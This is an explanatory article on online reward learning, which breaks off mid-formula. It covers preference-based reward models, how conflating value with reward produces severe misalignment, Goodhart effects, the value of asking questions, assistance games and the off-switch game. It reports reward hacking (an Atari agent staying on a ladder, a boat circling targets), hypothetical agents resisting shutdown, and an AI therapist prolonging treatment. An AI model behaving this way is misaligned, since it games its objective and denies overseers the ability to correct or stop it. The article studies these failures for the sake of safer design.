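# Online reward learning that asks the principal during deployment

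## What does it mean to learn the reward during deployment?

Online reward learning is an approach to building AI agents that keep learning what people want from them while they work. The agent keeps an estimate of the goal and of its own uncertainty about that goal, and it asks the people it serves before doing something that would be very bad for them if the estimate were wrong. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. In textbook reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the function that computes this score. In online reward learning, the agent has to learn the function, and it keeps learning it during deployment.

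*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains the idea through the story of King Midas. The king wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and a genie grants exactly that, so his food, water and daughter turn to gold too. The notes focus on what the genie could have done differently, rather than on the usual moral about being careful with wishes. If the genie had been aware that it might have misunderstood what the king wanted, it could have asked, before doing much damage, "are you really sure? even food?" The king would have said no, and a sensible genie would have learned something about the water and the daughter from that answer too.

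### The basic terms

An AI assistant might manage a small firm's email, calendar and files. The firm's owner is the principal, meaning the person or group an agent acts for and whose wishes define success. The state is the situation at a given moment, including the unread mail, the appointments and the free disk space. Actions are what the assistant can do, such as sending a reply or deleting a folder. The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

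The true reward is the function that would score every state, or every action in a state, as the owner would. Van Roy points out that anyone can write this function down for chess, giving 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to all others. Nobody can do this for an office, because it has too many possible states to list and the owner has never thought about most of them. The assistant therefore optimises a proxy reward, a written or learned function used in place of the true one. Suppose the owner asks for more disk space and the proxy awards a point for each gigabyte freed. Deleting the signed client contracts then scores as much per gigabyte as deleting old screen recordings, and the best policy under the proxy is to wipe the disk. Severe misalignment is behaviour that is optimal under the proxy but at or near the worst possible under the true reward.

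To compare whole policies one needs a single number for each. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use the average reward per step in the long run,

$$\bar{r}(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(S_1) + r(S_2) + \dots + r(S_n)\big]}{n},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $S_t$ the state at time $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ the expectation when the agent follows $\pi$. An optimal policy is one with the highest average.

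The reward of a state is what the principal gets from being in it, while its value is the reward the principal can expect to follow from it. A tidy archive gives a firm's owner no reward in itself, but it has value because somebody will one day need a contract in a hurry. To illustrate how the two can be confused, Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she eats them for her health, the assistant would serve her best by finding a healthier ice cream.

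Regret is the total reward lost relative to a stated standard, such as an assistant that knew the owner's wishes from the first day. Contracts lost through wrong guesses add to regret, as do the hours the owner spends answering questions, if the true reward counts them.

### How an agent learns a reward from choices

A principal who cannot write the reward down can often still recognise the better of two outcomes. The standard method therefore shows a person two partial trajectories, which are short sequences of states and actions, and asks them to pick one. In the office, the owner would pick a trajectory in which the assistant deletes duplicate photographs and frees two gigabytes over one in which it deletes the contracts and frees ten.

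One such choice proves little, since people are inconsistent and sometimes click on the wrong thing. The method therefore treats choices as random, with odds that depend on the reward. Write $h$ for the first trajectory and $h'$ for the second. Let $R(h)$ be the total reward along $h$, which is $r(s_0,a_0) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})$ if $h$ lasts $T$ steps and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. In the model that Van Roy describes, the probability that the person chooses $h$ over $h'$ is

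$$p(h,h') = \sigma\big(R(h) - R(h')\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The method adds up the reward along each stretch and passes the difference between the sums through the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns any number into a probability. The result is the probability that the principal prefers the first stretch to the second. It is 50% if the sums are equal, about 73% if the first sum is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to predict how often the stronger player wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

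Learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer the unknown function $r$ from the person's recorded choices. A computer searches for the $r$ that makes those choices most probable by minimising $-\sum \log p(h,h')$ over all pairs in which the person chose $h$ over $h'$. In practice, $r$ is a neural network called the reward model, and the search makes many small adjustments to its parameters. The reward model is useful because it can score situations that nobody has compared, but that is also why it can go wrong.

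Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) popularized the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they used it to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari video games. Raters compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer. Each experiment with real raters took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers also made two adjustments for things the basic formula leaves out. First, they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. Second, they normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero, because comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences in reward. Adding five points to every moment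 of both clips would not change the predicted choice.

The formula also assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward inside it. Alice does not, and neither does the owner who prefers a clip of the assistant filing contracts because the filing will be useful later.

### Three arrangements

Anyone who uses this method must decide when to collect the choices. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares the options for language models, where a trajectory is a written response to a prompt.

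Up-front reward learning, also called offline, gathers all the choices first. The initial policy writes every pair of responses, and the researchers fit a reward model to the resulting choices. They then keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy against it. Under this method, the office assistant would interview the owner at length and then ask no more questions.

A periodic arrangement repeats that procedure in rounds. After each round, the improved policy generates the next responses, so the new choices concern the system's current behavior rather than its initial behavior. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 400 batches with 64 choices in each, about 25,600 choices a round, and retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the data gathered so far. Shorter rounds give better results but require training new models more often, which soon takes an impractical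 amount of computation.

In the online arrangement, each round shrinks to a single batch of 64 choices, and the algorithm never retrains the reward model or the policy from scratch. After each batch it slightly adjusts the reward model, then the policy, and the adjusted policy writes the next batch, so the questions reflect its current behaviour. This looks like the natural choice for an assistant whose work changes from week to week, though the DeepMind experiments did not involve an assistant at work.

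### Two senses of "online"

In those experiments nobody was waiting for the responses, so a terrible one only added a data point. Asghari and colleagues did not even use human raters. They simulated the choices with a reward model built on a larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback. The same holds for the robots and Atari players of Christiano and colleagues, who also collected feedback while the policy was learning. In this training-time online learning, the reward model changes as feedback comes in, but a bad output harms no one.

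Deployment-time online learning happens while the agent's decisions have real consequences. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) contrast this with simulation, where no outcome is unacceptable because the worst that can happen is that somebody restarts the program. Real tasks have outcomes so costly that the agent must avoid them altogether, such as a personal assistant writing certain emails. The agent has to learn that such an email is unacceptable without sending it first.

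The purpose of a question also changes, from improving the reward model in general during training to informing a particular decision during deployment. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) contrasts this with methods that learn the reward in one phase and act in the next, which choose questions without considering what the agent will need to know when it acts. An assistant that learns and acts at the same time can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions. The office assistant may be equally unsure what the owner thinks of last year's newsletters and of the contracts. Risk is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the resulting loss, so the assistant should ask about the contracts, where the loss would be far larger.

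How much the agent does on its own also matters. An assistant that only drafts emails can rely on its owner to catch a bad draft. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* concludes that, when the reward is uncertain, a system that makes decisions on a person's behalf must be more risk-averse than one that gives advice.

In most of the large experiments, the agent learns the reward online only during training. These experiments are good evidence about how fast a reward model can learn from answers, but much weaker evidence about whether a deployed agent would stop and ask in time.

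### A reward or a permission

Much office software shows a confirmation box, such as "Delete 412 files?", before deleting something. The box is a query to the principal during deployment, but it involves no reward learning. The answer only determines whether those 412 files are deleted, and the program retains nothing from it, so an owner who says no on Monday will see the same box on Tuesday.

An agent that learns a reward treats the refusal as evidence about what the owner cares about. Once it hears that the contracts must stay, it should raise its estimate of how much the owner would mind losing the insurance policies and the tax records, and it may never need to ask about them. Leike and colleagues say that one of the main advantages of learning a reward separately from the policy is that the user does not have to give feedback on every interaction. The number of questions can then grow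 more slowly than the number of decisions, which is not possible under a scheme of pure permissions.

An agent that learns a reward can apply the principal's answer too broadly. Permission covers one case that the principal knows about, while a learned reward also covers cases the principal has never seen, including some where the lesson does not apply. Answers can also go out of date. For this reason, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preference change from round to round in its theoretical treatment of a human and an assistant who act together over many rounds and share one reward. An agent might sensibly ask for permission where a mistake would be irreversible and also learn from every answer it gets.

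### From Wiener to Van Roy

The worry behind these methods predates them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally, and warned that we had better be sure to give them the purpose we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

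Later authors often quote the warning but usually omit its middle part, which limits it to machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started, because they act so quickly and irrevocably that we lack the information to step in. We can therefore avoid the danger either by getting the purpose exactly right beforehand or by building a machine that we can still correct after it starts. An agent that stops to ask takes the second approach, because it waits when its slower principal would otherwise intervene too late.

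*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this idea as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. In earlier work, the robot watched a person and inferred the goal. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. In the cooperative game, the person can explain the steps, and the robot can ask what a button on the machine does.

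Two years later Leike and colleagues called for online feedback, partly because agents in experiments had learned to exploit reward models that were no longer updated. They added that the agent should ideally share responsibility for deciding when it needs feedback, for instance based on its own uncertainty, which brings the proposal closer to Midas's genie. Otherwise, giving relevant feedback in time could take far too much effort.

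In a related proposal, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, while user feedback adjusts their reward function. In their example, if a system made too many paperclips, human concern would lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this isn't guaranteed to work, and *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* disputes the plan. Their system would also be corrected after the first signs of harm, whereas the genie asks its question beforehand.

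The proposal as Van Roy put it in December 2025 takes up two paragraphs at the end of the lecture notes, with no theorem or experiment to support it. It contains three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. An agent that learns about the reward as it makes decisions, and does so whenever uncertainty about the reward creates a large risk, may be able to avoid severe misalignment. The notes say only that this "may be possible".
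2. Where the environment and the principal's preferences are complex, nobody can gather enough data up front to learn a reward function that is safe to optimise. The notes mention this as the situation in which online learning is especially necessary, and do not argue that it is the usual one. If it is rare, asking during deployment is mostly a convenience.
3. The field still needs reward learning algorithms that can do this at scale.

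## How can a small error in a reward produce very bad behaviour?

Marklund and colleagues built an example, small enough to check by hand, in which a small error in the reward leads to the worst possible behaviour. Often a slightly wrong reward leads to behaviour that is at worst slightly wrong. If that were always so, asking questions would hardly be worth the principal's time.

### Three states and two actions

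The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. It can stay there or try to move to the instrumental goal, but the move succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1 and is worth reaching only because it leads to the terminal goal, which the principal wants for its own sake. From the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal. The terminal goal has a large reward $M$, but the agent always returns to the common state after one step there.

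In the previous section's office example, the common state could be an ordinary day, the instrumental goal could be a day spent drafting a bid for a big contract, and the terminal goal could be the day the firm wins it. Chances to bid are rare and drafting is tedious, but a win makes up for both.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/20$, an agent that always moves waits 20 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step at each goal. A full round takes 22 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 19/22 ≈ 0.86 per step. This is the best average any policy can achieve, and in general it equals $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. The worst policy leaves the common state and then stays at the instrumental goal forever, earning −1 at every step. In the office example, the assistant would keep redrafting the same bid and never send it.

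Suppose the proxy is right about two of the states but scores the instrumental goal at 1 instead of −1. A designer could easily make this mistake, since a firm that is writing bids looks like a firm that is doing well. Under this proxy, an agent that always moves earns 21 every 22 steps, about 0.95 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1 per step. It has planned correctly, because staying is the best policy for the reward it optimises.

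### Mixing value into reward

This proxy mixes value into reward by giving the instrumental goal some credit for what follows it. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states but a high value, because the terminal goal comes right after it. Marklund and colleagues measure a state's value as the total reward, above the long-run average, that follows from it under the best policy. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 17.3 and the terminal goal about 19.1.

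They call this conflation and define it exactly. With $r$ as the true reward and $V_*$ as the value, a proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $0 < \beta \le 1$ such that

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_* .$$

The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is the share of value in the mixture. The definition includes the constants $c$ and $k$ because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the ranking of policies. The proxy with the 1 in it fits this definition with $\beta \approx 0.11$.

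The table shows what happens as $\beta$ grows, with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/20$ as before and the common state fixed at 0.

| Reward function | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average if always moving | Average if staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 20 | 0.86 | −1 |
| Proxy, $\beta = 0.10$ | 0.83 | 19.91 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Proxy, $\beta = 0.11$ | 1.01 | 19.91 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
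| Value alone, $\beta = 1$ | 17.27 | 19.14 | 1.65 | 17.27 |

At 10% conflation the agent still behaves perfectly. At 11% it behaves as badly as it can.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. Suppose the proxy conflates reward and value to at least some fixed degree $\beta_*$, however small, for every $M$ and $\epsilon$. Then for large enough $M$ and small enough $\epsilon$, any policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1.

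The proof compares staying at the instrumental goal with the two alternatives. Staying has to beat idling in the common state, which requires $\hat r(\text{instrumental}) > \hat r(\text{common})$. It also has to beat always moving, which requires

$$\hat r(\text{instrumental}) > \frac{\hat r(\text{common}) + \epsilon\,\hat r(\text{terminal})}{1+\epsilon}.$$

Marklund and colleagues substitute the values into these inequalities and show that both hold whenever $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. For a conflation of 0.1, the second condition requires $M > 900$, but these bounds are far from tight, and the table shows the agent failing at $M = 20$. When $\epsilon$ is small, the inequalities reduce to a rough rule that the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about $\epsilon + 1/M$, so less conflation is needed when the terminal goal is rarer and more rewarding.

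### Why the behaviour jumps

The behaviour doesn't get gradually worse as the proxy does, and a picture helps to explain why. Over a long run, each policy spends some share of its time in each of the three states. These shares add up to 1, so each policy can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner means spending all the time in one state. The terminal goal is at the top, the common state at the bottom left and the instrumental goal at the bottom right.

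Because the agent can rarely reach the terminal goal, its policies fill only a thin triangle along the bottom edge of the larger one. The left corner is the policy of idling in the common state, the right corner is the policy of staying at the instrumental goal, and the upper corner, barely above the base, is the policy of always moving. The edge between the upper and right corners is long and almost flat.

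In this picture, a reward function is an arrow, and the best policy is the point of the sliver farthest in the arrow's direction. When $M$ is large, the true reward points almost straight up, so the farthest point is the upper corner. The perpendicular to the long flat edge also points almost straight up, just to the right of the arrow. Conflation tilts the arrow to the right, and as soon as it crosses that perpendicular, the farthest point becomes the right-hand corner, at the other end of the edge.

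Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same geometry in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The achievable policies form a solid with flat faces, and the optimum sits at a corner. It jumps to a different corner once the angle between the proxy and true reward passes a threshold. The new corner may be nearly as good as the old one, but in the three-state example it is the worst.

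### How small is a small error?

There is an easy argument that small errors must be safe. Suppose the proxy is within $\delta$ of the true reward in every state. A policy's average reward is an average over the states it visits, so the proxy average $\hat{\bar r}(\pi)$ and the true average $\bar r(\pi)$ of any policy also differ by at most $\delta$. Let $\pi_*$ be the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the best by the proxy. Then

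$$\bar r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat{\bar r}(\hat\pi) - \delta \;\ge\; \hat{\bar r}(\pi_*) - \delta \;\ge\; \bar r(\pi_*) - 2\delta .$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high on the proxy as any other policy. The agent therefore loses at most $2\delta$ per step by optimising the proxy, in any environment.

The bound is correct, but it is too loose to rule out the worst policy in the example. The proxy there is off by 2 in one state, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4 per step. The actual loss is 0.86 + 1 = 1.86, the full difference between the best policy and the worst. The bound would rule out the worst policy only if $\delta$ were below 0.93, which is less than 5% of $M$.

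The requirement gets stricter as rewards become rarer and larger. Let $M = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 1/1000$. The best policy still earns only about 1 per step, and an agent whose proxy scores the instrumental goal at 1 still gets stuck there. The error is still 2, but that is now only 0.2% of the largest reward, so someone who checked the reward model state by state, on a scale from −1 to 1000, would probably consider it accurate. For behaviour, only the error's size relative to the average reward a policy can earn matters, and by that measure the error is large.

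An error can also be small because it affects very few states. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. If a proxy reward matches the first three values but scores the collision at 1, an agent that optimises it will crash the trains. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so one wrong value becomes harder to find by testing.

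Cross and colleagues also prove a version for continuous worlds with bounded rewards. For any true reward and any test of agreement, however strict, some proxy passes the test but has its maximum exactly where the true reward is lowest. They construct this proxy by adding a spike to the true reward at the worst state, thin enough that the proxy still passes. This doesn't contradict the $2\delta$ bound, because the spike is as tall as the whole range of rewards. The proof doesn't establish how often training would produce such a proxy, and they describe their construction as not particularly natural. Conflation seems the more realistic worry, since people often choose things for the sake of what comes later, as Alice did with her vegetables.

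### Where conflation is dangerous

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

1. Some states offer high reward but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states offer high value, and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

If either property were missing, the same error would do no harm. If moving out of the common state succeeded half the time, always moving would earn a true reward of 4.75 per step, so the agent would have no reason to stay at the instrumental goal for a proxy reward of 1. If instead the agent could not stay at the instrumental goal, the error would only slightly raise the good policy's proxy score.

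In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward gave credit for being close to the key. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for finishing at most once, but it keeps earning reward for as long as it stays on the top rung.

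Handwritten rewards have produced similar loops. In a boat-racing game, designers gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent drove in circles through the same targets without finishing a lap. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and circled it indefinitely.

The paper's more serious cases are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often treat the disorder by asking the patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. An AI that learned its reward from professional transcripts would probably give a short abstention a high reward, since it is a sign of progress. But a cured patient stops coming, and the reward then ends, so the policy that scores best on the learned reward might be to bring about one-minute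 abstentions for years. Marklund and colleagues admit that a well-meaning provider would notice and correct this fault, but the corrected system might prolong another intermediate step instead.

Their other case is shutdown. Conflating value with reward can make an agent resist being switched off even when the principal's goal is for it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown have value under that goal, so a proxy that conflates value with reward rewards the agent for taking them. The agent can keep collecting this reward only if it never finishes shutting down. This differs from the usual worry, which is that an agent will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goal afterwards.

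How far these stories support the theorem is debatable. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and no one has yet proved a general theorem for environments with the two properties. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The Atari result is real, but the harm was a low score in a video game.

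Karwowski and colleagues studied how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation continued. This figure includes slight falls as well as steep ones, and people's mistakes about rewards are not random, so the rate for real reward models could be higher or lower.

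### Leaving something out altogether

A proxy can also go wrong by leaving out something the principal cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with $L$ attributes, such as the quality or quantity of various goods. The principal always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy includes only some of the attributes.

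Their first result is that if the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of a missing attribute remained, the agent could give up a little more of it to gain some of an attribute that the proxy counts. In the office, an assistant whose proxy counts free disk space and fast replies but omits the archive would eventually sacrifice the whole archive.

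This can be harmful without being catastrophic. In one of their examples, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can drop below zero, the proxy's optimum is about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their plots for this example, optimising the proxy first raises the true utility and then lowers it below its starting level, whichever pair of attributes the proxy contains.

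The paper's second theorem gives the exact condition under which the harm becomes unlimited. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the principal's utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one reason to expect the condition to hold, because each further gain in what the proxy counts is worth less to the principal while the losses elsewhere keep growing.

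Listing every attribute in the proxy does not fully solve the problem, because the weights may still be wrong. Cross and colleagues consider a restaurant agent whose reward counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it might buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to very dissatisfied customers. The agent would still end at a point where no attribute can rise without another falling, but how bad that point can be depends on which trade-offs are possible.

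### When a wrong reward does little harm

Some proxies differ greatly from the true reward but are still safe. Marklund and colleagues mention the advantage function, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best action. In the three-state example, always moving scores 0 at every step and staying at the instrumental goal scores −1.86, so the agent moves. The advantage depends on value too, but it credits the agent only once for reaching a valuable state, so the agent gains nothing by staying there. However, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

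Weak optimisation also protects the principal. In the three-state example, an agent that tosses a coin at every step takes 43 steps per round on average and earns a true reward of 18/43, or about 0.42, per step. That is half as good as the best policy and far better than the −1 earned by an agent that perfectly optimises the slightly wrong proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that weak optimisation gives this protection much more widely, and that catastrophe comes from an agent's competence. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. They accept that most known cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards have been benign, and that designers can typically patch a flaw once they find it.

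The same paper includes a theorem that supports limited optimisation. Under a mild condition, however little information about the true reward is available, there is a proxy carrying only that much which, if optimised to a limited degree, does better than the best policy chosen with no information. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the right degree in practice. Limiting optimisation also limits the good an agent can do, so the paper suggests learning preferences online as a possible way to reduce the risk without that sacrifice.

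Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. The first is for the agent to keep every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain measured by the proxy is a true gain. This is hard to arrange, because the agent would have to leave alone a long, unwritten list of things. The second is for the principal to update the proxy at regular intervals to contain the attributes that matter most at that moment. The agent improves these attributes for a while before the priorities shift. The principal gains at every step, provided that the agent does not destroy resources for nothing or change the world faster than the principal can react. If the agent might destroy resources for nothing, the principal's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies makes the process converge to the best state the principal could have.

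This is a theoretical argument for correcting the reward during deployment, and its speed limit resembles Wiener's warning about machines that act too fast for us to intervene. But in the model, the principal has to watch the state of the world and intervene on a fixed schedule, while the agent has no uncertainty about its proxy and never asks the principal a question.

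## When is it worth stopping to ask?

Every question takes some of the principal's time and attention, so an agent needs a rule for deciding which questions to ask. In decision theory, an answer is worth the difference between what the agent can expect to achieve with it and without it, and the agent should ask when that difference outweighs the time and attention the question takes.

### What an answer is worth

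Suppose an agent is considering a single action. Let $U$ be how much better the action is for the principal than doing nothing, measured in true reward. The agent doesn't know $U$, but it has a probability for each value $U$ might take, and $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the average of $U$ under those probabilities.

Without asking, the agent has only the average to go by. It acts if the average is positive and otherwise does nothing, so it can expect $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. If it asks first and the principal answers correctly, it can act in exactly the cases where $U$ is positive, and it can expect $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. If the question costs $c$, asking pays when

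$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) > c .$$

Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information. It is never negative, because an agent that has an answer can still do whatever it would have done without one.

Suppose again that Midas's genie is deciding whether to grant his wish. There is a 95% chance that the king wants exactly what he stated, in which case granting the wish is worth 10. There is a 5% chance that he does not, in which case granting it causes him a loss of $L$. Asking a question subtracts 1 from the payoff.

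| Loss $L$ if the wish is wrong | Grant the wish at once | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 1000 | −40.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

Asking yields 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 whatever the loss, because the king says no in the bad cases and the genie then does nothing. Granting the wish without asking yields 9.5 − 0.05$L$. The two are equal at $L = 20$, so the genie should act without asking when the possible loss is below 20 and ask when it is above 20. Above $L = 190$, granting the wish without asking is worse than ignoring the king.

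### Risk, and answers that last

The genie's doubt is 5% in every row of the table, but it should ask in only two of the three because the risk, 0.05$L$, differs between rows. An office assistant may have no idea whether its owner would like a blue heading on the newsletter. If the owner would gain 1 or lose 1 with equal probability, the answer is worth only 0.5, and the assistant should not ask. But if the assistant is 99% sure that a folder is rubbish, and deleting it gains 10 when the assistant is right and loses 500 when it is wrong, the answer is worth 5, and the assistant should ask.

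A high risk alone doesn't justify asking. If granting the wish could gain the king only 0.5 but could lose him 1000, the genie should decline without asking, because even if the king said yes, he would gain less from the wish than he lost by being interrupted. The value of information is the smaller of the expected loss that an answer would prevent and the expected gain that it would make possible.

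So far we have assumed that each answer is used for one decision and then discarded, as with a confirmation box. At $L = 10$ an answer is worth 0.5, half its cost. If the same answer settled three such decisions, it would be worth 1.5, and the genie should ask. At $L = 100$ an answer that settled twenty decisions would be worth 100, which would justify a long conversation with the king. This reuse is the economic case for learning a reward instead of collecting permissions. The case weakens as later decisions become less like the first, because what the owner says about contracts is only partial evidence of what they want done with tax records.

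*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) presents a method for robots that chooses both what to ask a human expert and when to ask it. The robot asks sparingly while it works, and each question is an easy choice between two actions.

### The assistance game

Real agents choose among many actions, and people reveal what they want in many ways besides answering yes or no. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a cooperative game that covers these cases. Researchers now call games of this kind assistance games.

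At each step, the human and the robot see the state $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$. Their shared reward is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. The robot cannot see $\theta$, so it starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as it watches the human act. A question can be one of the robot's actions and the answer one of the human's, so the game needs no separate rule about asking. The best pair of policies includes a question wherever asking increases the expected total reward.

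In the paper's small example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

A robot that learned nothing would make 50 of each and get a reward of 50, since 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. A robot that knew $\theta$ exactly would get about 67.8 on average. Full knowledge is therefore worth 17.8, by the same subtraction as in the genie's case. Now suppose the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. After seeing this one choice, the robot can get 66.7 on average, a gain of 16.7, which is about 94% of the possible improvement. The principal can therefore be useful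 without describing her whole reward function, as long as she gives the information that changes the robot's decision.

She can also do better than acting as she would without the robot. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples earn her 1.02 and one of each earns her 1, so on her own she would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who acts as if the robot were not there is, in general, not the best teacher, even for a robot that expects such behaviour.

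Their second theorem shows that if a robot will get no further information, its best policy is to optimise the average of the rewards it considers possible. Two robots with the same average should therefore act the same way, even if one is almost sure of its estimate and the other has serious doubts. Doubt about the reward affects the best policy only when the robot can still do something to resolve it.

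These games are much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, because the robot's current beliefs contain everything it needs from the past. But they are still hard. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers had studied them only in simple settings because larger ones require both intractable planning under uncertainty and an accurate model of the human.

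### Will the agent accept a no?

Asking is useful only if the agent waits for the answer and respects it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this in a game with one decision. A robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Acting is worth $U$ to the human and being off is worth 0.

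Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets the robot act when the action is worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) .$$

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when it does her no harm. The formula then becomes the value of information with no penalty for asking, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative $U$, waiting is strictly better. This holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good, because the human will let it act if it is right and stop it if it is wrong.

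The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty about $U$. Suppose its beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with an average of 1. Waiting gains about 0.08 if the standard deviation is 1, and about 0.76 if it is 3. A small penalty for asking would outweigh the first gain but not the second.

People make mistakes, though, and the paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a human who often errs when little is at stake and rarely when much is. If the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

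$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

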